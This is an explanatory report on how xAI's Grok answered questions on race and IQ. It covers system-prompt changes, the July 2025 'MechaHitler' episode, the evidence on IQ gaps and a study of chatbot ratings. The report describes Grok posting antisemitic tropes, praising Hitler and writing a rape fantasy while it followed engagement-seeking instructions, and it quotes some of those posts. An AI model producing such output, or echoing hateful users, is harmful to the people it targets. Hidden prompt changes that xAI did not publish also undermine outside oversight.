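# How xAI, Elon Musk and Grok handled candid answers on race and IQ

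## What Musk promised, and what a candid answer on race and IQ would contain

Grok is an AI chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. Musk calls it "maximally truth-seeking" and argues that rival chatbots, especially OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, distort their answers to be politically correct. Questions about race and IQ are a hard test of that claim. Psychologists have measured differences in average test scores between American racial groups for about a century, but they still disagree about the causes, and racists have long used the numbers. A chatbot can go wrong by hiding the measurements or by presenting a disputed explanation as settled.

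Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Two years later it took over X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business. The AI arm became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October, after President Donald Trump pressed for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Frank reported in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026). The current model, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September 2026. People can use Grok through its app and website, in Tesla cars and on X, where a user can tag it under a post and get a public answer. It also searches X posts in near real time, so arguments there feed into its replies.

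Training and the system prompt shape those replies in different ways. In the first phase of training, engineers run a model over an enormous body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, calls the result the base model. Later phases use example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards some outputs over others. Training takes months. Musk said on 10 November 2026 that the next version, Grok 4.8, had only just moved from the first phase into reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

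A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, which the chatbot reads before every user's message. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes, and the change takes effect at once without retraining the model. A new line can alter the tone, the sources the model relies on, and how readily it discusses a sensitive subject. It cannot undo what the model absorbed in training, and a vaguely worded line can have odd effects because the model applies it to every question. Since May 2025 xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders can tell when the prompt changed. They have no similar record of changes in training.

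### The pitch up to June 2025

Musk was complaining about "woke" AI, his term for AI with a left-leaning bias, before he founded xAI. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the danger of "training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI's chatbot was being "trained to be politically correct". He said he would build an alternative called TruthGPT, "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe".

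When Musk announced xAI that July, he said a politically correct AI would be "incredibly dangerous" and gave the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another version of the argument is that a powerful machine that has learned to put diversity above truth might kill people to meet a diversity target. The reasoning is speculative, but it explains why Musk treats a chatbot's politics as a safety issue.

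When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it promised that the bot would answer "spicy" questions that other systems turned down. In a June 2025 column carried by TechCentral, Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee recalled Musk's joke about the bot's sarcasm: "I have no idea who could have guided it this way."

When X's paying subscribers got access to Grok in December 2023, they found it giving progressive answers on social justice, climate change and transgender identity. David Rozado, a research scientist, gave it the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. It scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT, and Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and media personality, also complained of "woke" answers. Musk replied that Grok was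 trained on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense". Peterson thought academic writing was just as much to blame.

Google gave Musk his best example in February 2024, when users of Gemini found that it drew female popes and black Nazis. Google had adjusted the system so that a request for, say, a lawyer would not always produce a white man, but the adjustment also affected historical scenes, where it made no sense. Google apologised. Musk wrote that the episode had exposed the company's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Lee conceded in TechCentral that both companies had tampered clumsily with their products, but he argued that Google could improve Gemini with better and more varied data, while keeping Grok "non-woke" would mean narrowing its sources. His argument holds only if those sources are sound, which Musk's supporters deny.

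*Elon's Monster*, a late-2024 essay by James Weitz, tried to show that the sources are unsound. It appeared in *Aporia*, an online magazine sympathetic to genetic explanations of group differences. Weitz asked Grok about the doll experiment that the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark published in 1947. Black children in the study tended to prefer a white doll to a brown one, and Kenneth Clark's testimony on this research figured in the 1954 Supreme Court case that ended legal school segregation. Grok gave the familiar account that the experiment demonstrated the harm of segregated schools. But the Clarks had also tested children in integrated northern schools, and 71 per cent of those said the brown doll "looks bad", against 49 per cent in the segregated South. Gemini and ChatGPT did no better. The example is fair, because writers had copied a simplified story from each other for decades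 and all three chatbots learned it. Weitz's other test was weaker, since Grok said it was "woke" when he first asked and said it wasn't when he asked again later.

In a comment under the essay, a reader described asking Grok how far genes and environment explain racial differences in IQ. Grok replied with what the reader called a long lecture, which mentioned systemic racism and said that people vary more within races than between them. After a long argument over the genetics literature, Grok agreed that it had contradicted itself. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, and chatbots often concede to a persistent user whether or not the user is right. The reader still rated Grok above some rivals, which refused to discuss the subject at all.

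xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Users discovered a line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had acted alone. On 25 March, Musk posted that xAI was "the only major AI company with an absolute focus on truth", whether or not the truth was politically correct. Users asked Grok about the claim, and IBTimes' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments* (2025) reproduced its reply that Musk's remarks were "partly true but exaggerated" and that OpenAI and Anthropic "also value accuracy". A chatbot has no inside knowledge of what companies value, so the reply doesn't settle whether Musk was right, but it does show that xAI had not trained Grok to repeat his claim.

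In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. The published prompts included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". When asked about the Holocaust that spring, Grok gave the figure of about six million murdered Jews but then expressed scepticism about it, saying numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI called this a programming error. Lee thought Grok had followed its instructions. The prompt's wording is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

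In June, Musk called one of Grok's answers "objectively false" and accused it of "parroting legacy media". A user had asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok had answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. On 21 June, Musk announced that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

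The replies to Musk's call were public, but there is no known count of them by subject, and xAI has not said which ones it used, if any. An open call on X would almost certainly have drawn claims about race and IQ, but that is a guess, and it is not known whether any such claims reached Grok's training. Fifteen days after the call, xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction to Grok's system prompt.

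### Musk's argument

The argument behind these posts has three premises: rival companies suppress true claims for political reasons, removing that pressure makes a chatbot's answers more accurate, and Grok removes it. If all three hold, Grok should be the most truthful chatbot. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk was still making that comparison in July 2026.

The Gemini pictures show that a large company did adjust its product for a social purpose and that the adjustment produced falsehoods. They are weaker evidence of suppression, because Google's adjustment added something untrue and withheld nothing. A flat refusal to discuss average scores would be stronger evidence, but the only report of one so far comes from the reader of Weitz.

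Whether removing the pressure on a chatbot makes it more accurate depends on where its bias comes from. If a company adds the bias late, through its choice of example answers or a system prompt, skipping that step should produce a franker model. In his reply to Peterson, however, Musk placed the bias earlier, in the text that every chatbot learns from. If he is right, a company that doesn't intervene will end up with a "woke" model, as xAI did, and can correct it only by pushing the other way, discounting some sources and adding new material. Grok could also have picked up ChatGPT's habits more directly, since Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own.

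A push in the other direction can still make answers more accurate if the person pushing knows better than the sources. Anyone can check this for the doll experiment, because the Clarks printed their table, but Musk gave no figures when he declared the answer on political violence false. The plan of June 2025 made him and his volunteers the judges of what was factually true, which is different from removing pressure. Grok had also had political instructions before then, as shown by the line protecting Musk and Trump, which xAI withdrew after users found it.

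### Four questions inside "race and IQ"

A candid answer on race and IQ states what the evidence shows, including unwelcome facts, and how certain each part is. It has to separate four questions: whether average scores differ, how large the difference is and whether it has changed, what causes it, and what it implies about an individual.

An average score gap is the difference between two groups' mean test scores. It does not by itself show what causes the difference or how any individual would score. The existence of such gaps in the United States is not seriously disputed. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. In 1996 an American Psychological Association task force led by Ulric Neisser reported in *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* that the gap between black and white Americans was about one standard deviation and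 might be shrinking.

In *Black Americans Reduce the Racial IQ Gap* (2006), William Dickens and James Flynn compared the samples that test makers had used to set their scales, and estimated that black Americans gained 4 to 7 IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002. J. Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen, the best-known hereditarians of the time, objected to the choice of tests and found a much smaller gain. Most of the competing estimates put the gap at 10 to 15 points.

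The gap means little for a single person. If it is the full 15 points and both groups' scores have the same spread, about one in six members of the lower-scoring group scores above the other group's average. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group scores higher about one time in four. With a 10-point gap, this happens nearly one time in three.

Most of the confusion is about the cause of the gap, and much of it comes from the word heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that goes with genetic differences. Neisser's task force put it at about 45 per cent for IQ in childhood and about 75 per cent by late adolescence. The second figure does not imply that three quarters of a gap between two groups is genetic, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed why in 1970. If someone scatters seed from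 one mixed bag over two plots, one with uniformly rich soil and one with uniformly poor soil, every difference in height within each plot comes from the seed, so heritability is 100 per cent. But the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

Jensen answered that high heritability still limits what the environment can explain. If genes account for 75 per cent of the variance within a group, environment accounts for 25 per cent, and the standard deviation of its effects is 15 times the square root of 0.25, or 7.5 points. A purely environmental gap of 15 points would require the two groups' average environments to differ by two standard deviations, which Jensen thought implausible. Flynn replied that young Dutch men gained about 20 points on the same military test between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for their genes to have changed. Whatever raised their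 scores caused little variation within any one generation, because it reached nearly everyone at once.

### What the two sides hold about the cause

Neisser's task force concluded that the gap did not come from any obvious bias in the tests or simply reflect differences in income and class. It found little direct support for cultural explanations and none for a genetic one. "At present, no one knows what causes the differential", it wrote. Richard Nisbett and colleagues, who updated the review in 2012, leaned further towards environmental causes.

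The hereditarian view is that genes explain part of the average IQ score gaps between racial groups. Russell Warne defended it in *Between-Group Mean Differences in Intelligence in the United States Are >0% Genetically Caused* (2021). He argued from five kinds of evidence:

- the gap is widest on the tests that best measure general ability;
- the tests appear to measure the same thing in both groups;
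- a formula links heritability within groups to heritability between them;
- polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects, differ between populations;
- among people of mixed descent, more European ancestry goes with higher scores.

Warne acknowledged that the data were inconclusive and that the size of any genetic contribution was unknown. His critics answer that using the formula requires already knowing how much the groups differ in the relevant genes, which is the point in dispute. Ancestry also correlates with skin colour and social circumstances, and polygenic scores from studies of Europeans predict poorly in people of African descent.

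Kevin Bird tested the genetic claim directly in *No Support for the Hereditarian Hypothesis of the Black–White Achievement Gap* (2021). He calculated polygenic scores for education in African and European samples and looked for signs that natural selection had made the populations diverge. He found none when he used estimates from comparisons within families, which remove much of the influence of social background. He calculated that without such selection, the expected genetic difference is far smaller than hereditarians suppose. His result is evidence against genes explaining a large share of the gap, but it cannot prove that the share is zero.

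Specialists disagree more than the official statements suggest. In a survey of intelligence researchers that Heiner Rindermann and colleagues published in 2020, respondents attributed about half of the gap to genes on average, but they were few and self-selected. A candid answer would include that disagreement and the fact that nobody has identified genetic differences that account for the gap.

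## The July 2025 instruction to be "politically incorrect" and the antisemitic posts

Outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" instruction because of the "white genocide" episode two months earlier. The term refers to the claim that someone is organising the murder of white South African farmers because of their race, and Grok kept raising it for several hours on 14 May 2025. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has often promoted the claim. PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found no evidence that the South African state had sponsored or organised such killings. Grok had rejected the claim earlier in May, according to The Forward's *Calling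 itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies*.

The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, but it did not name the person who made the change. Besides publishing the prompts, xAI promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok around the clock. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* welcomed the publication, "if the company sticks with it".

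Published prompts show only part of how a company steers a chatbot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed to tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Retraining is one possible explanation. When someone asked for openness about controls other than the prompt, xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point". Even so, of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their main chatbots.

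### From 4 to 9 July 2025

On 4 July, after weeks of complaining that Grok parroted the media, Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". He wrote, "You should notice a difference when you ask Grok questions," but didn't say what the difference was.

On Sunday 6 July, xAI added new lines to the published prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced two of them in *July 2025*. One instructed Grok to look for sources from all sides when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without telling the user. The other was the "politically incorrect" instruction. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, published in Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted that the new wording went further than the May prompt, which had only warned Grok against deferring blindly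 to the media.

Users saw Grok's answers change before the worst posts appeared. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Forward reported that on the Sunday Grok had also blamed "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity" in Hollywood.

The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was the account's owner and remarked on her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." The phrase is an antisemitic meme that people post in response to Jewish names. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) traced what seemed to be the video in the screenshot back to 2021 and reported that the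 woman appeared to have no connection with the account.

When users asked what it meant, Grok presented the stereotype as an observation. It wrote of an "all-too-common pattern with Jewish surnames" and said such names "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", but gave no figures. It told critics that "truth ain't always comfy". Within a few replies, it was arguing for persecution. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, Grok named Hitler, who it said would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively".

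Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and wrote a detailed rape fantasy about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right platform Gab, was delighted, saying that "incredible things are happening."

xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon, Pacific time. Later the Grok account announced that the company was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before publication. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day. On Wednesday 9 July, Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X without mentioning the episode, and that night xAI released Grok 4.

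### The condition that claims be "well substantiated"

The instruction was that Grok's response should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", but only "as long as they are well substantiated". Some accounts, including Czopek's, left out the condition. Without it, the instruction looks like a plain request for provocation.

Read literally, the instruction covers part of what a candid answer on race and IQ requires. A model that followed the condition could state the average score gap and report the hereditarian view and the arguments for it, but it couldn't present that view as fact.

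The surname posts did not meet the condition at all. To show that people with Jewish surnames are unusually common among those who celebrate children's deaths, someone would have to count them and compare their share of that group with the share of Jews in the population. Grok's only evidence was one account, probably run by a troll, and a picture of someone else.

This does not clear xAI of blame for the wording. The company did not define what counted as substantiation, and it instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints" from the media were biased. That warning did not cover factual reporting, but a model may not keep the two apart. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. If he is right, the words "politically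 incorrect" could make Grok more likely to write like people who use them as a boast, and the requirement to substantiate claims might do little to prevent that.

X was also a poor place to look for evidence. Czopek found that Musk's June call for politically incorrect facts had drawn claims that second-hand smoke is a myth and that Michelle Obama is a man.

### The dispute over the cause

Many reports blamed the lines that xAI had published on the Sunday. Willison called them his "best guess" at the cause. The timing fitted, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction as soon as the scandal broke. Grok also wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters", but this is poor evidence, since a chatbot can't inspect the changes its makers have made and will produce a plausible story when asked. The same evening, Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration",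 although xAI had not yet released a new model.

xAI gave a different explanation in the night of 11 to 12 July. According to xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), engineers had changed some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares the material the model receives, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. By mistake, the change attached a set of discarded instructions to the bot's prompt. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI shut the bot down.

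Engineers then ran ablations, removing instructions to see whether the bad answers stopped. xAI singled out three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and an instruction to answer "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said that together these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

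This explains several things that the published lines don't. The antisemitic posts came on Tuesday, almost two days after the Sunday edit. They appeared on X, and xAI said that none of its other services were affected. In many of them, Grok went along with extremists who were encouraging it. The discarded instructions also banned links and citations, which made it harder to see whether a claim had support.

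But the "Jewish executives" post appeared more than a day before the faulty update, so the update can't have caused it. The Sunday edit might have, though it isn't clear whether the edit or the post came first that day. xAI's statement doesn't mention the "politically incorrect" instruction, and the company didn't explain why it had removed it. The two explanations are compatible. If the old instructions were added to the existing prompt, as xAI said, Grok had both sets in its prompt for at least part of those 16 hours, and each may have worsened the other's effects.

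Outsiders can't settle the matter. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find the line about offending politically correct people, so the bot had been running on instructions that xAI had never made public, despite its promise in May. xAI also updated the GitHub files by hand, so a published edit may have taken effect on a different date. The company released no results from its ablations. It did not give the number of trials, list the posts it used, or say whether it had tested the "politically incorrect" instruction alongside the others. Outsiders could paste the discarded lines into the version of Grok that xAI sells to developers, but they could not recreate the code that fed Grok threads from X.

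### Why so few words had so large an effect

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quoted, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt. He argued that a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one edit was enough for Grok, xAI had been careless about safety when it built the model. He overstated the contrast, because determined users have gotten ugly material from many chatbots. But his objection applies whether the blame falls on the published prompt lines or the discarded ones.

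Hall said the weakness was the unfiltered internet text that models learn from. He told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic parts of that text. He compared the episode to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users baited into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. OpenAI has since hired many people, often badly paid, to remove such material from its data.

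Musk first explained the posts on 9 July by saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That fits the exchange about Hitler, in which a user suggested there was a problem to be dealt with. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases Grok brought up Nazi themes without prompting, which fits Musk's explanation less well.

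On 12 July Musk went further, writing that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). His post is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement, which had just called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", and is much closer to Hall's view.

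It also complicates Musk's case against his rivals. In 2023 he had blamed Grok's "woke" answers on its training text. Now he complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. If the training text contains material for both, loosening a chatbot's restraints may bring out either one, depending on the prompt, and won't automatically make the chatbot more truthful.

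### The critics and xAI's apology

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". NPR noted that the League had defended Musk earlier in the year, when many other Jewish organisations would not.

Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. "You turn the dial for politically incorrect," he said, and a flood of politically incorrect posts will follow. He is right that small edits matter. The New York Times later found that xAI's prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. But the dial comparison is too simple, because the instruction was conditional. xAI soon gave Grok 4 the same instruction.

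In *No Grok No*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, treated the episode as the third in a series, after the February line that shielded Musk and Trump and the South African affair in May. He wrote that each was worse than the last and that three in a row "is enemy action". The record does not prove intent, but it does show that the safeguards xAI had promised in May were not enough. The company said it routinely tested the bot's prompt against the kinds of people who use X, yet a faulty update went live and ran for most of a day.

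Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argued that whoever has sole control of an AI system will almost inevitably adjust it to suit his own interests and worldview. This describes the February line better than the events of 8 July, which only caused trouble for xAI.

xAI did not play the episode down. "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced," it wrote, in what Engadget called a rare apology. It deleted the discarded instructions, replayed the threads that had set Grok off to check that the fault was gone, and promised closer monitoring and more checks before each release. When users complained that the repair had lobotomised the bot, Grok answered that truth-seeking meant "rigorous analysis, not blindly amplifying whatever floats by on X".

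### What happened to the wording

xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" instruction from Grok 3's prompt, but Grok 4's prompt contained it by 11 July, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. News stories from the following week disagree about whether xAI then removed it again. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI had removed the instruction, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quoted it as still in force. The most likely reason is that xAI kept separate prompt files for its different models and for the bot on X, and the reporters were looking at different ones.

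On 15 July xAI changed Grok 4's prompt again. When asked for its surname, the new model had searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler", so xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025, *xAI*). Another new line addressed its tendency to look up Musk's opinions.

A mid-July version of Grok 4's prompt also tightened the condition, requiring politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated "with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". That would rule out the surname posts, which rested on a false anecdote. It helps less with race and IQ, where hereditarians and their critics both cite empirical studies but disagree about what follows from them. A model could follow the new wording and still present a contested inference as a finding.

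The stricter wording doesn't seem to have lasted. A copy of the Grok 4.1 beta prompt from December 2025, in elifuzz's collection *grok* (2026), has only the original phrase "well substantiated". An unofficial guide, *Grok 4.1 Beta*, describes the same rule.

If elifuzz's copy of the prompt for the next version, Grok 4.20, is accurate, rules that apply directly to race and IQ had replaced the instruction by February 2026. The rules let Grok discuss "empirical statistics about groups and group averages" where relevant, but forbid it to use them to "justify different normative or moral valuations of people". They also forbid it to support or "steelman" (make the strongest case for) slurs or tropes about any group.

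These rules separate facts about groups from judgements of their worth, which the July 2025 wording did not. They allowed Grok to state the average score gap but not to treat it as a ranking of people. They don't mention causes, so a model could either classify the hereditarian view as an empirical claim and discuss it, or classify it as a trope and decline to set out its best arguments.

There is no official text to check the February copy against. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated its published prompts on 18 November 2025, three months before the date on that copy.

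## What Grok and Grokipedia have said about race and ability

System prompts show how xAI wanted Grok to answer. Finding out how it does answer would require putting the same questions about race and IQ to Grok and its rivals many times and comparing the replies. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is an old one, Gizmodo's *We Tested AI Censorship*, in which reporters tried 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, including race, on an early Grok and four rivals. They gave each chatbot each prompt only once and warned readers that the test wasn't conclusive.

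The direct evidence is therefore a single conversation reported by The Atlantic, a study of how chatbots rate a related claim, and the encyclopedia Grok writes. A single conversation is anecdotal because a chatbot's answers are partly random and may differ the next time.

### The "good scientist" test

On 11 July 2025, two days after xAI released Grok 4, The Atlantic described asking it to judge from race and gender whether someone was a "good scientist". According to the summary in Briefly's *Grok Says White, Asian, and Jewish Are the 'Good Races'*, Grok 4 first objected to the premise, then looked up statistics on Nobel Prize winners and picked out white, Asian and Jewish men. It called the pattern "correlational, not causal" and said it ignored individual merit and the barriers some groups had faced. The summary doesn't give the exact wording of the request or the number of attempts.

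Grok's statistics may have been correct, but they can't support the conclusion. Nobel figures show what share of the winners comes from each group. Judging a person requires the share of each group's scientists who are good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group has 1,000 scientists and another has 100, and that 10 per cent of each are good. The larger group then has 100 good scientists and the smaller has 10, so about 91 per cent of good scientists come from the larger group. Yet a scientist from either group has the same 10 per cent chance of being good, so knowing their group doesn't help predict whether they are.

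Jews make up about 0.2 per cent of the world's population but have won roughly a fifth of Nobel Prizes, a much higher rate that group size alone doesn't explain. Ancestry still doesn't show how good a scientist is, because almost nobody in any group wins a Nobel Prize, and the rate reflects schooling and opportunity as well as ability. Group averages can also change quickly. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, David Robert Grimes wrote that Jewish soldiers scored poorly on American intelligence tests in the First World War, but Jews scored above average by the Second.

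Grok's figures didn't support a prediction about individuals, and its caveat, "correlational, not causal", doesn't correct that mistake. The caveat is about why a pattern exists, and people can make good predictions from correlations they don't understand, as insurers do.

### How Grok rated an argument about "genetic interests"

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) starts from an exchange on X. A user posted about an EU plan to open the Erasmus student exchange to several North African countries, and another asked Grok whether it was true. Grok's sceptical answer mentioned "native interests", and later in the conversation it offered Frank Salter as a valid reference. Salter's book *On Genetic Interests* (2003) argues that people have a genetic stake in the survival of their ethnic group, and that mass migration threatens it. The book is popular on the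 far right, but mainstream evolutionary biologists reject its argument.

Salter begins with inclusive fitness, the accepted idea that a gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives who share it. He then extends the idea from families to whole ethnic groups. Scarso and colleagues object that genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them, so members of a group aren't kin in any biologically meaningful sense.

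The researchers asked each model to rate three statements from 0, "completely unreliable", to 100, "fully supported by scientific consensus". The target statement didn't mention Salter, race or IQ. It moved from altruism among relatives to the claim that when "migration or mixing erodes this genetic continuity", natural selection favours institutions that keep populations distinct. The two controls were a textbook account of natural selection and a claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built by exercise. The researchers instructed each model to ignore political, moral and cultural considerations and to reply with only a number.

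Scarso and colleagues tested Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. The first two rounds covered one model from each company, and the later ones covered 20 or more versions. The researchers tested the public websites by hand and also used the API, which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. They repeated each API test 20 to 30 times, with randomness set to its minimum. Every model handled the controls correctly, so general ignorance of biology can't explain the differences on the target.

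In the third round, through the API, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the target statement an average of 74.8 and Grok 4 Fast 70.0. These quick versions powered the default Grok on X. Their reasoning variants, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 50.5 and 54.0. The older Grok 3 and the standard Grok 4 gave 30.0 and 24.2, well within the rivals' range of 15 to 45. The paper describes the Fast scores as two to five times higher than everyone else's, which slightly overstates the gap with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gave 45.

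The scores from Grok's website changed much more over time than the API scores for the same model:

| Round | Model | Website average | API average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October – 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In the first round, the website's answers ranged from 10 to 92. Five days after that round ended, they had settled between 70 and 75, and xAI had not announced a change. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a message that cited xAI insiders on an update to Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues call the change a "silent patch" and say they don't know what it was. Their figures suggest that xAI may have begun sending the website's questions to Grok 4 Fast, which gave exactly 70 in every API run later in the month.

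The February average of 5.5 is misleading because thirteen of the fifteen runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. The researchers interpreted the zeros as a malfunction because Grok's slower versions on the same website averaged 19.0 and 33.7 and never returned 0.

The "politically incorrect" instruction is also unlikely to have caused the high ratings. xAI put that instruction in the prompts for its own apps, but developers who use the API normally write their own prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast still gave about 75 through the API, which suggests that the high ratings come from its training.

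The test is limited because the models could answer only with a number. The target statement mixes accepted biology with an unsupported conclusion, so a model could reach 70 by averaging the parts, without endorsing the conclusion. But rival models mostly gave the same statement much lower scores. The study also used only one disputed statement, so its scores can't show how the models would answer questions about IQ.

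Scarso and colleagues think refusing was the most defensible response. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website, and GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November, but their successors gave scores. By this report's definition of a candid answer, refusing is a poor second best because it doesn't tell the user which step of the argument fails. Grok's "Thinking" version did better in February, when it gave low scores and explained each one despite being instructed not to.

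### Grokipedia's entry on race and intelligence

xAI launched Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025. Musk promised that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, reported. An entry is in one way better evidence than a chat, because every reader gets the same text and no user has steered Grok towards it.

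The Verge's *Grokipedia is racist, transphobic, and loves Elon Musk*, published two days after Grokipedia launched, gives the fullest press account of the entry on race and intelligence. The entry states that average scores differ and lists IQ scores for different races. It also states that "the extent to which genetics contribute to between-group differences remains contentious". The Verge doesn't report what the entry says, if anything, about whether the gaps have changed or what an average implies about an individual.

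The article also says the entry claims that science shows some races are more intelligent than others, but it quotes no sentence that makes this claim. The missing quotation matters because listing average scores is not the same as ranking races by intelligence. The entry's policy section cites *Mankind Quarterly*, which The Verge calls a pseudoscientific journal with ties to white nationalism.

Wikipedia's entry also reports that average scores differ and that many of the gaps have narrowed. Unlike Grokipedia, it states that genetics does not explain the differences and that scientists agree the cause is environmental. That is firmer than the evidence allows, since Kevin Bird's study did not rule out a small genetic contribution. Grokipedia calls the cause "contentious," which accurately describes opinion among specialists, but the word alone does not convey how little direct genetic evidence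 there is.

Some readers had been waiting for an alternative to Wikipedia. Quillette's *Cognitive Distortions* (2022) argued that a group of Wikipedia editors had decided to stop trusting research on mental testing. It quoted an FAQ in which the editors described the field as one where racists "can push racist ideas without being constantly contradicted". Distrusting particular authors can be reasonable, but distrusting the whole field would also discredit Dickens and Flynn's finding that the Black-white IQ gap has narrowed.

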